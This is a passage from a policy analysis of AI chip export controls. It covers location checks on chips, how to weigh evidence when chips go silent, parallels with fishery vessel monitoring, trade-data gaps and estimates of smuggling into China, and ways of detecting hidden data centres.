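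Critics also worry that location software could become spyware or give governments a way to watch private companies. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Act, replies that timed signals would reveal only a chip's approximate region, not its models, data or computations. It adds that chip operators already collect more detailed data, such as power use and temperature. The reply is convincing about the signal's contents, but any new software on a valuable chip can have flaws, and data that a company holds for its own purposes raises different concerns when a foreign government can demand it.

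Supporters also argue that BIS could approve more chip sales if sellers could show where their chips were. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says that without location checks, BIS must choose between broad restrictions, which push customers towards Chinese chips, and looser ones, which allow more smuggling. Huizenga's version asks Commerce to recommend more flexible export rules for chips with security mechanisms, but it does not require Commerce to relax any, so a company that pays for the checks would have no guarantee of being allowed to sell more chips.

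## When a chip or its owner does not answer

Some chips in any large stock will not respond to timed signals or attestation requests, usually for ordinary reasons. IAPS lists chips that never report, and chips that stop after reporting normally, among those a regulator should find suspicious. Before acting on that suspicion, the regulator needs to know how often honest owners' chips also fail to report.

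### Why chips go silent

| Cause | Typical pattern | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Breakdown | One chip or one server stops; the rest of the site answers | Repair log; the maker's record of the returned part |
| Network outage | Every chip behind one connection stops at once, then returns | Replies after reconnection |
| Storage or transit | The chip has never answered, or stops on a date the owner gave in advance | Warehouse receipt; a look inside the box |
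| Disconnected secure site | The owner declared it before the silence began | Signed replies that staff carry out; a visit |
| Resale | Silence follows a payment or delivery | The buyer's report; a reply from the new address |
| Theft | A server or pallet disappears at once | Police report, insurance claim and door records |
| Diversion | A batch stops soon after purchase, and nobody can check the explanation | Freight records; the chips turning up elsewhere |

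Theft and diversion are hard to tell apart, because a police report proves only that the owner reported a theft. An insurance claim is somewhat better evidence, since the insurer loses money if it accepts a false claim.

Regulators should record late replies separately from missing ones. IAPS applied the strictest version of the timed-signal test to real network timings and expects that chips near a landmark server might fail it more than half the time. In its data, a signal from Seoul to Shanghai and back took about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than one from Seoul to Bratislava and back, though Bratislava is nine times farther away. AI Frontiers suggests that a deliberately slowed reply could be detectable because it would make the area where the chip might be implausibly large. IAPS is more doubtful that anyone could tell a deliberate delay from a bad connection.

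### The odds for a single silent chip

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a regulator monitors 100,000 chips. In a year 5% of them fail, smugglers divert 0.5%, and every chip in both groups stops answering. That makes 5,000 failures and 500 diversions, or about 96 and 10 a week. The diverted share of the silent chips is:

500 ÷ (5,000 + 500) = 9%

If officials treated every silent chip as smuggled, they would be wrong about ten times out of eleven.

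The answer depends heavily on the failure rate. The American supercomputing centre that Avellar and Grunewald cite replaced only 0.45% of its chips a year, less than a tenth of the rate in the example. The diversion rate is just as uncertain. AI Frontiers reports estimates for smuggling into China in 2024 that range from tens of thousands of chips to a million.

| Chips that fail each year | Chips diverted each year | Diverted share of silent chips |
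|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5% | 9% |
| 0.45% | 0.5% | 53% |
| 5% | 0.05% | 1% |
| 0.45% | 0.05% | 10% |

The supercomputing centre's figure is probably too low for this purpose. It counts only chips that staff physically replaced, but a working chip also stops responding when its server's power supply or network card fails. The figure also amounts to only about five replacements a year, so one bad batch would change it a lot.

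A regulator could replace these guesses with its own figures by picking a few hundred silent chips at random in the first year and tracing each one until someone finds it or proves what happened to it.

### Groups of chips and recent sales

At a 5% annual failure rate, a site with 1,000 chips loses about one a week. If forty stop responding in the same week, they almost certainly have a common cause. That cause may be a temporary outage, but any chips still not responding two weeks later deserve much more attention than a single failed chip.

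Bayes' rule shows how much more:

new odds of diversion = old odds × (share of diverted chips with the sign ÷ share of failed chips with the sign)

In the example, the old odds of diversion to failure are 500 to 5,000, or 1 to 10. Suppose that 60% of diverted chips go silent in a large group and stay silent for two weeks, but only 2% of failed chips do. Multiplying the old odds by the ratio of these percentages, 30, gives new odds of 3 to 1, so the chance of diversion rises from 9% to 75%.

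A recent sale has a similar effect. If chips are sold once every five years, only 3.3% of ordinary failures will fall within 60 days of a sale. If half of all diversions occur in that period, the ratio is about 15 and the chance of diversion is 60%. The 60 days should start when the new owner confirms that the chips are running, because chips cannot respond while they are being shipped. New hardware tends to fail early, which would lower the ratio somewhat.

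The regulator shouldn't multiply the two ratios. A smuggler who buys 200 chips and ships them on at once produces both signs in a single act, so the second sign adds little evidence.

Smugglers could respond by removing chips slowly. At the 5% rate, an owner with 1,000 chips should have about 50 failures a year, and normal variation would put the number between 36 and 64 in most years. Another 100 silent chips would be obvious in the yearly total even if the owner spread them out, but another ten would be hard to distinguish from chance.

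### How fishing law treats a silent transmitter

For more than twenty years, fisheries authorities have had to deal with tracking devices that stop reporting. Many fishing boats carry a device that automatically reports their position, partly so that officials can see whether they enter restricted waters. A captain who wants to fish in those waters benefits if the device stops working.

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1766* (2025), which has applied since 10 January 2026, requires a captain whose tracking device fails to send the boat's position by other means at least every four hours. A captain who misses a report must send it immediately or return to port. If the monitoring centre receives no automatic positions for 12 hours, or the captain's own reports stop, it must contact the captain or the operator without delay. Its database must distinguish positions the captain sent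 from automatic ones, which is sensible because a captain can type in any coordinates.

After a failure, the boat may leave port again only when the authorities confirm that the device works. They can let it sail before then for repairs, or in exceptional cases when repairs are delayed, as long as the captain keeps sending positions. The captain also needs their approval to remove the device. If the centre loses contact with the same boat more than three times in a calendar year, the authorities must examine the device and investigate whether someone tampered with it.

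Other rules follow the same pattern. NOAA Fisheries' *Manual Position Reporting Requirements for U.S. Vessel Operators in the Pacific Islands* requires captains to report their position every four or six hours, depending on the type of boat. Those who fail to do so may have to stay in port until the tracking device works. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 2347/2002* (2002), a repealed rule for deep-sea fishing, required a report every two hours and treated repeated breaches as serious infringements. England has extended tracking to boats under 12 metres, whose licences have required a working device since May 2025, according to the Marine Management Organisation's *I-VMS licence condition requirements for under 12 metre fishing vessels*.

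It is much less clear how well authorities enforce these rules. Figures are scarce on how many boats go silent, how many return to port and how often inspectors find tampering. In principle, owners have a strong incentive to comply because a boat that can't leave port earns nothing, but authorities could weaken that incentive by granting exceptions freely. The reporting interval also leaves room for cheating. According to Afloat's *New EU Fisheries Control Regulations From January 10th 2026 Published by SFPA* (2025), boats of 12 metres or more may report every two hours until July 2027, when the interval drops to 30 minutes.

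Unlike a fishing boat, a data centre never has to come into port, so a chip regulator must withhold something the owner needs, such as approval for the next shipment. Claims of broken equipment are easier for a chip regulator to handle, because a broken chip can't compute, while a boat with a broken transmitter can still fish. An honest owner therefore loses little by handing over the chip to prove that it is broken.

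### From a retry to a presumption of diversion

The steps below adapt the fishing rules to chips. The deadlines are illustrative.

| Time since the last reply | Step | What closes the case |
|---|---|---|
| First day | Automatic retries through several landmark servers | A signed reply |
| Days 2 to 7 | Grace period, with a notice to the owner | A reply once the fault is repaired |
| Days 8 to 21 | The owner explains and supplies proof | The maker's receipt for the failed part, or a certificate of destruction |
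| Days 22 to 30 | Video check, or a request to send the chip in | The right chip, with a signed reply if it still works |
| Days 31 to 60 | Visit | The chip, or solid evidence of its loss |
| After day 60 | Presumption of diversion | Later proof from the owner |

When many chips stop answering at the same time, or one stops soon after it is sold, the regulator should skip the grace period and ask for an explanation at once.

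Asking for proof separates most failures from diversions. Suppose it closes 90% of the failures in the earlier example and no smuggler can provide the proof. About 10 failures and 10 diversions a week would remain, so half the open cases would involve real smuggling, up from 9%. If forged certificates fooled the regulator in one diversion out of five, it would record about 100 smuggled chips a year as broken. A returned part is therefore better proof, because the maker can examine it, while a certificate is only as reliable as the scrapyard that issued it.

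If the owner says an unresponsive chip is in storage, the regulator can ask the owner to mail it in. Avellar and Grunewald would treat a late arrival or signs of tampering as grounds for an investigation or a visit. They also suggest that BIS keep spare chips to lend to owners in the meantime, so that an owner whose chip turns out to work is not left without one.

IAPS discusses a stronger response, in which a chip stops working if nobody can verify its location. A milder version would slow the chip's connections to other chips until the owner showed that the chip was being used legitimately. A regulator can't send a command to a chip that is off the network, so the chip would have to enforce the limit. It would need a reliable clock to measure the time since its last successful check. Shutting chips down this way could make smuggled ones useless without anyone finding them, but a long network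 outage could also shut down a hospital's servers. Slower connections would do less damage, because the chips could still run small jobs.

### Who has to prove what

American export law leaves most of the burden with the government. As Avellar and Grunewald explain, Nvidia or a server maker is not liable for what happens after a distributor resells its chips unless it knew the reseller intended to divert them. Sellers must ask questions when they see warning signs, and they may not deliberately stay ignorant. BIS could declare a batch of unresponsive chips a warning sign, which would require sellers to ask about the batch before shipping the customer more chips.

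Under a duty to account for chips, the regulator would have to prove that the owner held the chip, using the registry and the matching reports from seller and buyer. The owner would then have to prove what happened to it. This is fair because the owner has the repair logs, the contracts and usually the dead chip, while the regulator knows only that a reply was missed.

The presumption of diversion could justify refusing to approve new shipments, and the chip would count as missing in the registry. The presumption should not be enough to convict anyone of smuggling, because some honest owners will be unable to prove what happened to their chips. A fire may destroy the records along with the servers, or a repair company may go bankrupt with the parts in its warehouse. Such owners should be able to reopen the case when new evidence turns up.

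Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, argues in Tech Policy Press that location checks would make honest companies spend time and money reporting false alarms, while sophisticated smugglers carried on through intermediaries. His concern about honest companies is reasonable, since the illustrative example has ten honest breakdowns for every diversion. But handling each breakdown can take little time and money if the owner can upload a month's repair receipts in one file and the regulator matches the serial numbers automatically. Visits are far more expensive for both the regulator and the owner, and BIS is short of staff, so most cases have to close without one.

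### Sites without an outside connection

Some owners keep their chips off outside networks for security. The regulator should make them declare this in advance, since the claim is much less believable once the chips have stopped responding. Similarly, EU fishing law does not count being out of network range as a failure for boats under 12 metres.

A disconnected site can still use attestation. The regulator sends a new random number, staff carry it inside on approved media, each chip signs it, and staff bring the replies out by a deadline. The regulator must not send a year's numbers at once, because the owner could then have the chips sign them all in January and sell the chips in February.

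The signed replies prove that the owner could still reach the chips, but they don't prove where the chips were, because staff could have sent the number to another site. A landmark server inside the building could time the replies without an outside connection. But IAPS warns that landmark servers are easier to take over when an adversary can physically reach them, and this one would be in the owner's building. Random visits are more reliable. If the armed forces refuse to admit inspectors to a military site or let hardware leave it, they can offer only their own assurance, which their government may accept but a treaty partner probably would not.

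### Owners who ignore a written request

Data-centre owners often fail to answer official questions, even when the law requires an answer. The EU's energy reporting rules made reporting mandatory (Green Web Foundation, *What we’ve learned about the sustainability of datacentres in Europe*), and the first reports were due by 15 September 2024 (EUDCA, *Energy Efficiency Directive*). About 770 sites took part, or 36% of those eligible (International Institute of Refrigeration, *Renewables represent 87% of energy consumption in EU data centres*).

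The 36% figure is approximate because it depends on an estimate that more than 2,000 sites were eligible. The European Commission published an analysis of the data it received and is preparing a package of measures on data-centre efficiency. The package may improve later reporting rounds, but it will not provide the 2024 data for the more than 1,200 sites that sent nothing.

Texas had a similar result when its utility commission asked data centres about their water and electricity use. Martinez (2026), in *Most data centers ignore Texas surveys about their water use*, reported that fewer than a third of the companies replied. The 28 that replied described 92 facilities, some still in development. Brad Buckley, a Republican state representative, said the bad data made for a bad study.

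Some of the missing answers may have been the state's own fault, because planners first had to find out how to reach the operators, as Martin (2026) explained in *There's No Comprehensive Mailing List for All Texas Data Center Operators*. By September, officials were calling the reporting mandatory and dozens of operators faced possible legal scrutiny, according to Collin Chronicles' *Texas Data Centers Risk Legal Action After Majority Ignore State Water Inquiries* (2026). Martinez and Ford (2026) found in *Texas' crackdown on data centers exposes limits of state law* that the penalties were light and that existing law might give the state little leverage.

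There is no American response rate to compare with those of other national energy surveys. In March, the federal energy statistics agency, EIA (2026), launched pilot surveys covering 196 companies, and it told Senator Elizabeth Warren that answering was voluntary. It had published no results by late November, when it proposed an annual survey of every data centre with at least one megawatt of computing equipment, enough for about 780 H100s. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that EIA expects 1,400 respondents to spend about nine hours each on the form, but does not state whether they would have to answer.

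If an AI regulator had a registry, it would start with an advantage over the energy and water agencies, because chip makers' sales records would show who ought to reply. It could treat a silent owner much like a silent chip. It would first check that its letter had arrived, then send a second one to a named director. If that failed, it could ask the owner's suppliers and cloud customers what they knew, giving priority to cases where the owner had bought the most chips. Owners with nothing to declare should have to confirm that in writing, as in BIS's 2024 proposal.

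## Finding hidden chips in trade, sales and company records

When nobody has declared a set of chips, a regulator does not know which owner to ask about them. But most of the companies that made the chips, sold them and carried them across a border kept records for their own reasons.

### How many chips could be hidden

The simplest calculation starts from the world's whole supply:

most chips that could be hidden = chips made − chips traced to an owner

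With the figures that Koopmanschap and Barten take from Epoch AI's ownership count, the limit is 20.2 million − 15.7 million = 4.5 million chips. This limit is very loose, since further research might trace all but about a million of these chips. Even a million chips could fill 100 clusters of 10,000, which satellites could probably find, or 62,500 clusters of 16, which satellites could not find.

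The total is uncertain because it relies on the sales estimates in *Data on AI Chip Sales* by You, Somala and Edelman (2025). A 5% error in the total would be about a million chips, more than twice the central estimate for chips smuggled to China in 2024 and 2025.

The subtraction also assumes that the traced owners still have their chips. If a cloud company bought 10,000 chips and secretly sold 3,000 of them, the 15.7 million would still include all 10,000. The true number of hidden chips could therefore be higher than the "limit".

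Component records can narrow the estimate of how many chips were made. If a designer receives 8 million memory stacks and each chip needs eight, it can have made at most a million chips. If 5% fail during packaging, 950,000 should remain, so reported sales of 900,000 would leave 50,000 unaccounted for, some of which may be unsold. According to its *AI chip components documentation*, Epoch AI assigns components to the quarter in which factories used them, because finished chips may not sell until a later quarter.

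Customs records can help locate hidden chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses such records to estimate that 72% of AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China made itself. A regulator could compare each country's net imports with the chips held by known owners there, and start looking where the difference is largest.

### Two records of one shipment

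When a server goes from Malaysia to China, Malaysian customs should record an export and Chinese customs an import. Economists compare such pairs of records, which they call mirror statistics, to find smuggling and tax fraud. They take both countries' figures for the same product and period, convert them to one currency, subtract one from the other and try to explain the difference.

*Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, Epoch AI, September 2026) compares Chinese and Malaysian trade records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion difference is the basis for the estimate of about $3 billion.

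The US indictment of men linked to Super Micro concerns about 80,000 chips worth $2.5 billion, by Epoch AI's count. At that price, the $3.2 billion trade gap would equal roughly 100,000 chips. The same servers might appear in both the trade gap and the indictment, so adding the two figures could count them twice.

Two countries' figures rarely match even when everybody is honest. Four ordinary causes could contribute here:

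| Cause | How it creates a gap | Could it explain $3.2 billion? |
|---|---|---|
| Freight and insurance | Importers usually include them in the value; exporters don't | No. Adding 10% to Malaysia's figure gives only $0.66 billion |
| Time at sea | Goods leave in one year and arrive in the next | No. An average week of this trade is worth about $37 million |
| Stops on the way | Malaysia records Hong Kong as the destination; China records Malaysia as the origin | Possibly |
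| Product codes | One country records a server, the other a box of parts | Possibly |

The third cause is the most troublesome because UN statistics treat Hong Kong and mainland China as separate, as AEI's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025) points out. Malaysia also makes servers. TrendForce (2025) relays a report that Super Micro's plant in Johor could ship up to 5,000 racks a month. If a Malaysian-built server reached mainland China through Hong Kong, it could appear in China's figures for imports from Malaysia but not in Malaysia's figures for exports to China, even if everyone reported honestly.

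Legal trade was large enough to cause such a mismatch. Until April 2025 Nvidia could sell China the H20, a weaker chip designed to comply with export rules, and China imported almost $18 billion worth, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). If about a fifth of that had arrived through Hong Kong in Malaysian-built servers, it would account for the whole gap.

A regulator could test this explanation by adding Malaysia's server exports to Hong Kong and seeing whether the gap closes. It could also check the monthly figures. If legal H20 servers explain the gap, it should have shrunk sharply after April 2025, when the chip began to need a licence. The average value per kilogram would help too, because AI servers cost far more per kilogram than ordinary ones.

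The direction of the gap suggests smuggling. China does not forbid the sale of these chips, so Chinese importers have little reason to misdescribe them, but exporters evading American controls do. Malaysian customs has caught exporters doing this. In June 2026 it seized 72 servers, worth 52.9 million ringgit, that were declared as "computer components", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports a similar case in October. These seizures make smuggling a more plausible explanation, but the October shipment was worth only 0.4% of the gap.

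The trade figures are therefore consistent with smuggling but do not prove it. They justify a search through individual export declarations, which only Malaysia can do thoroughly. Its government has promised to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, with help from customs and enforcement agencies (Alhadjri and Zain, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*, 2026).

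### What customs figures leave out

Most chips cross borders inside other products. AEI calculates that US net imports must be around 15% of the world's chips, but official US chip imports are only 3% of the world total. Investigators looking for AI chips therefore have to examine trade in servers and other computers, where the categories can be too broad to distinguish an AI server from much cheaper equipment.

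A sudden rise in imports is also hard to interpret. Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, up from $402 million a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. Malaysia was building large data centres, so most of the machines may have stayed there. To find out, an investigator would have to count the chips in those data centres and compare the count with imports.

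Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud provider, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, according to Bloomberg reporting that Epoch AI quotes. Nvidia's catalogue of Megaspeed's sites listed servers with the equivalent of about 86,000 chips. The difference is about 50,000 chips, or 37% of the imports. Some of these may have been in warehouses or at sites Nvidia did not visit. Epoch AI models the share of them that went to China as anywhere from none to all.

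Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote that to the best of his knowledge Megaspeed had diverted no chips to China (EconoTimes, *Meeks Says NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang Acknowledged Chip Diversion to China*, 2026). But he acknowledged to congressional investigators that some Nvidia chips had ended up there (Gioino, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, 2026). Two days later, senators questioned him about Megaspeed at a public hearing (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) listed no public charges as of 1 December. A registry with serial numbers could have settled much of this, because investigators would have known which 50,000 chips to look for.

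### C4ADS's *Covert Compute*

C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, looked for individual purchases and shipments. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) combined Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate data to identify three ways restricted Nvidia chips probably reach Chinese users.

The first pathway is direct purchase by universities and research institutes. Between July 2025 and January 2026, they bought at least 56 restricted chips worth $1.7 million as part of much larger contracts. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and its defence industry. The second pathway is trade through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China. C4ADS identified 50 such shipments, worth about $13.4 million, between 2023 and 2025.

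The third is opaque company ownership, and the example is Megaspeed. The evidence here is weaker, because Kondi writes only that the company's ultimate owners "may have ties" to China, and such ties would not prove that any chips went there.

Unlike national trade totals, records like these give an investigator details such as a named buyer, a date or a contract. However, they capture very little of the trade. The 50 shipments are worth about 0.4% of the $3.2 billion gap between Chinese and Malaysian statistics, partly because Kondi counted only chips that the documents name explicitly and the government records cover just six months.

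Kondi concludes that the findings "almost certainly understate" the true volume. That is a safe conclusion, since a partial search can hardly have found everything, but the records give no basis for estimating how much is missing. They are also bound to overrepresent buyers such as public universities, whose procurement records outsiders can sometimes read, because a private company can buy a thousand servers without publishing anything.

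Advertisements are another public source. In *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline*, WireScreen, a firm that sells company data, identified Chinese resellers that claimed to supply restricted Nvidia chips to Russia. CNAS found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese marketplaces. Sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable. Several sellers may advertise the same chips, and others may advertise chips they hope to find after a customer pays. A listing is still a useful lead, because an investigator can contact the seller and ask for a serial number.

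### Estimating the total

*AI Chip Smuggling into China*, an early IAPS study, described smuggling as limited but likely to grow. By 2025 researchers were trying to estimate totals much larger than the cases they could document. CNAS estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled to China in 2024, and Epoch AI gives the 90% range of that estimate as 20,000 to 800,000.

The range is wide because CNAS had to multiply uncertain numbers. Epoch AI's version of part of the calculation assumes that 38 to 150 sellers were active in 2024 and that each handled 204 to 12,000 chips a year. Multiplying the low figures gives about 7,800 chips, and the high ones give 1.8 million. Neither extreme is likely, so the model draws values at random from each range, multiplies them and repeats this many times. The middle result is the central estimate.

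Epoch AI made two estimates, one from each end of the trade, and combined them.

The first starts with chips that allegedly left legitimate supply chains. The court documents and press reports in Epoch AI's database cover about 282,000 H100-equivalents. The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases, both unproven, make up 89% of that. In the model, as few as half of the Super Micro chips and none of the Megaspeed chips may have reached China. Taking the midpoints of these ranges leaves about 190,000. The model then assumes that reports are about 80% accurate, which leaves roughly 150,000, and that investigators and journalists have detected about a quarter of all smuggling, which brings the total to about 600,000. The full simulation has a median of 530,000.

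The second estimate starts with sellers in China, as CNAS's does, and adds chips that buyers obtained without a middleman. Its median is 700,000 H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI gave more weight to the first estimate, but the combined median, 660,000, is closer to the second. The model repeatedly averages a draw from each distribution, and both distributions have a long tail of very high values, so a single very high draw can raise the average. Averaging also narrows the range, which is justified only if the errors in the two estimates are different. The estimates partly rely on the same cases and newspapers, so the true uncertainty is probably greater than the published range suggests.

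| Estimate | Period | Chips (90% range) | H100-equivalents, central estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 |
| ChinaTalk, building on CNAS | 2024–25 | 378,000 (191,000–1.01 million) | 452,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024–25 | 466,000 (211,000–1.09 million) | 663,000 |

The figures in the table are from Epoch AI's comparison, so the one for CNAS differs slightly from the rounded 140,000. The estimate Tavenner cites, more than 450,000 chips for 2024 and 2025, fits Epoch AI's count of chips, whereas the very similar 452,000 from ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology, is in H100-equivalents.

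All three estimates cover chips physically moved into China. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both later estimates borrow from CNAS and all three rely on much the same reporting. ChinaTalk's own *How Much Compute Does China Have?* expresses the hope that the American government secretly has a credible figure.

### What detected cases cannot tell

Nobody has measured the share of smuggling that investigators detect, and most of the disagreement about the total amount smuggled comes from different assumptions about that share. Epoch AI assumed a quarter after looking at detection rates for tax evasion (about 25%) and corporate fraud (33%). Its report gives a plausible range of 10% to 80% in the text but 10% to 60% in a note. Detected cases involve 150,000 H100-equivalents, so the total would be 1.5 million at a detection rate of 10% and fewer than 190,000 at 80%.

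A newly discovered case doesn't necessarily mean the true total is higher than estimated. Suppose prosecutors uncover another scheme involving 100,000 chips. With the detection rate fixed at 25%, the model would add several hundred thousand chips to its estimate. But if prosecutors found the scheme because they had improved their detection, the true total might not have changed.

The detected cases may also be unrepresentative. Epoch AI assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through middlemen, partly because every known diversion case involved them. But middlemen have to find customers, which makes them easier for journalists to discover. Epoch AI acknowledges that a company buying chips only for itself would be much less likely to appear in the data.

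Random checks would give a better estimate. If inspectors picked 1,000 exported chips at random from a registry and could not find 20 of them, they could estimate that about 2% of all exported chips in the registry were missing, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 3%. This estimate would not depend on tips, journalists or an assumed detection rate, but it would leave out chips that were never registered.

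### Rewards for informants

Employees can know things that customs forms don't record. A sales manager may have noticed that a customer has no data centre, or an engineer may have helped to pack machines that were not supposed to be moved. Five of the eight proposals for international agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten examined include protection for whistleblowers. But protection alone may not be enough, because the industry is small and an employee who reports a large customer risks their career.

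CNAS also wants Congress to offer informants money, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. The commission's whistleblower programme can give an informant 10% to 30% of the penalty the agency collects. It has paid out more than $2.2 billion since 2011, so the tips must have contributed to between $7 billion and $22 billion in penalties. CNAS thinks several smuggling cases from 2024 could each have led to a penalty above $200 million. At the same percentages, a $200 million penalty would earn the informant $20 million to $60 million.

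Senators from both parties introduced a bill for such a programme in April 2025, and CNAS urged Congress to authorise one two months later. CNAS also proposes allowing private lawsuits on the government's behalf, as the False Claims Act does for fraud against the government. A person who knew of a violation could sue the company and keep part of the penalty. This would help BIS, which is short of staff, because private lawyers would do much of the work.

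Both ideas depend on a penalty to share, so they should work well against an established American server maker but poorly against a foreign shell company that has already spent its money. Large rewards would also attract speculative tips, and BIS would need staff to sort through them. Even so, the programme is probably the best value among the measures here, because it pays only for tips that lead to penalties, and a single tip can identify the chips, the buyer and the people involved.

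Informants are less useful for finding small clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten note that smaller sites employ fewer people and attract less public attention. Three servers in an office might need only one technician, who may be a relative of the owner and so less likely to report them.

Companies can also report their own violations. According to Tavenner, BIS already uses voluntary disclosures and tips from industry, alongside trade data and intelligence. A chip maker's rivals and distributors have a motive to report violations because they lose sales to anyone who ignores the rules. The regulator has to consider this motive when it weighs an accusation.

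### Warranty claims and customer complaints

Repair requests can reveal where a chip is. If a maker sold a chip to a company in Malaysia and a repair request for the same serial number arrives from Shenzhen, somebody has moved the chip. To detect this, the maker only needs to compare the address on each request with its sales records.

An informed smuggler will avoid the maker's repair service, but the final customer may not know the chip was smuggled. If smugglers have diverted 100,000 chips, 5% fail each year, and owners send 1% of the failed chips to the maker, it would receive 50 repair requests a year from people other than the recorded buyers. Each request could lead to the original buyer and every other chip in that buyer's order. A legitimately resold chip can also be sent in by someone other than the recorded buyer, so the first step is to ask that buyer for a transfer report.

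Complaints can reveal hidden chips in a similar way. A customer who paid for new servers and received used ones may send the maker photographs, labels and the seller's name. Installation staff can also see where chips end up. According to a report that Epoch AI quotes, a broker told reporters that one $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company was so large that Nvidia employees had to inspect the installation. Even if that account is inaccurate, companies that service expensive machines often visit them on site, and a regulator could require these companies to report any serial number they find in the wrong country.

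### Following the money

Only two of the eight proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison include financial intelligence, which is surprising given what AI chips cost. A thousand H100s at $30,000 each cost $30 million. A bank should notice if a six-month-old company with two employees and no revenue pays a server distributor that much.

The bank can see who paid and who received the money, but not whether the servers arrived. The regulator's registry lists only declared chips, so it doesn't show who has paid for undeclared ones. Comparing the bank's payment records with the registry would show which buyers had spent heavily on servers without registering any. Many would turn out to have bought ordinary servers or paid on behalf of a parent company, and a quick check of their invoices would clear them.

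Prosecutors can also build a fraud case from what a buyer told its supplier and what it paid, without tracing every server to its destination. In early 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that the press linked to Nvidia chips, and prosecutors said the transactions totaled $390 million, according to sources that CNAS cites.

Bank secrecy limits which financial records a regulator can get. The regulator could not reasonably demand the accounts of every company that buys computers, so it would have to begin with a trade gap, a tip or a missing registry entry. Foreign banks may answer slowly or refuse. But the owner of a hidden cluster has to pay for rent, electricity and staff every month, and those payments may lead investigators from the company that bought the chips to the building where they are running.

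## Finding hidden data centres by their physical traces

A regulator can also look for the buildings that house hidden chips. A working chip turns nearly all its electricity into heat, so a building full of chips needs a large power supply and cooling equipment. The number of chips mostly determines how much of this an outsider can notice.

### Power and cooling at four sizes

Koopmanschap and Barten allow about 1 kW for each H100-equivalent. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, adds 60% for cooling, for a total of 1.6 kW. Both figures are realistic for current sites. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that one Google data centre has 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 MW of computing equipment, or 1.2 kW per H100-equivalent before cooling.

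| H100-equivalents | Power, without and with cooling | Usual cooling equipment | What looks similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1–0.16 MW | A few ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container | A large share of commercial buildings |
| 1,000 | 1–1.6 MW | Air-cooled chillers on a roof or concrete pad | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 10,000 | 10–16 MW | Rows of cooling towers or a large chiller plant | Much larger buildings |
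| 100,000 | 100–160 MW | Big arrays of cooling towers or chillers, often beside a substation | Heavy industry |

The most important change in cooling equipment comes between 1,000 and 10,000 H100-equivalents. A site with 1,000 has the same cooling equipment as a hotel. Large, ground-mounted cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. Since 10,000 H100-equivalents fit into about 2,000 square metres, a row of towers beside a building that small is a strong clue.

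### What satellite images show

An analyst can recognise a large data centre in commercial satellite images where each pixel covers 50 centimetres or less, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. The main hall usually has a large, flat, pale roof. A warehouse may look the same from above, but it has trucks and loading bays around it, while a data centre has transformers, rows of backup generators and clusters of fans. These signs vary by country. In hot, dry places such as the United Arab Emirates, for example, the substation may be indoors.

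Counting a data centre's cooling units gives a rough estimate of its power. For Colossus, xAI's data centre in Memphis, Epoch AI's method gives 200 to 500 MW, and the published capacity is 300 MW. An estimate that wide can show that a site is very large but is too imprecise to confirm an inventory of its hardware.

Images work well for checking what a company has said about a known site. In April 2025 the developer Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. An image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel did not appear to be nearing completion until August, though Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". In Memphis, a photograph taken from an aircraft showed 35 gas turbines at Colossus when the available permits covered 15.

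In both cases the analysts already knew where to look. The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch. Its study deals mainly with sites of at least 50 to 100 MW. High-resolution images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. At the lowest price, photographing Malaysia's 330,000 square kilometres once would cost about $5 million, and analysts would still have to examine the images.

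Epoch AI starts its search for American data centres with news, permits and existing databases. It acknowledges in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that some sites will be too obscure to appear in any of these, and that many sites below 100 MW could together hold significant computing power.

### The 10-megawatt limit

Software can do some of the searching. A data-centre classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025 recognised every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). Koopmanschap and Barten rely on this classifier for their claim that satellites reliably detect sites above 10 MW.

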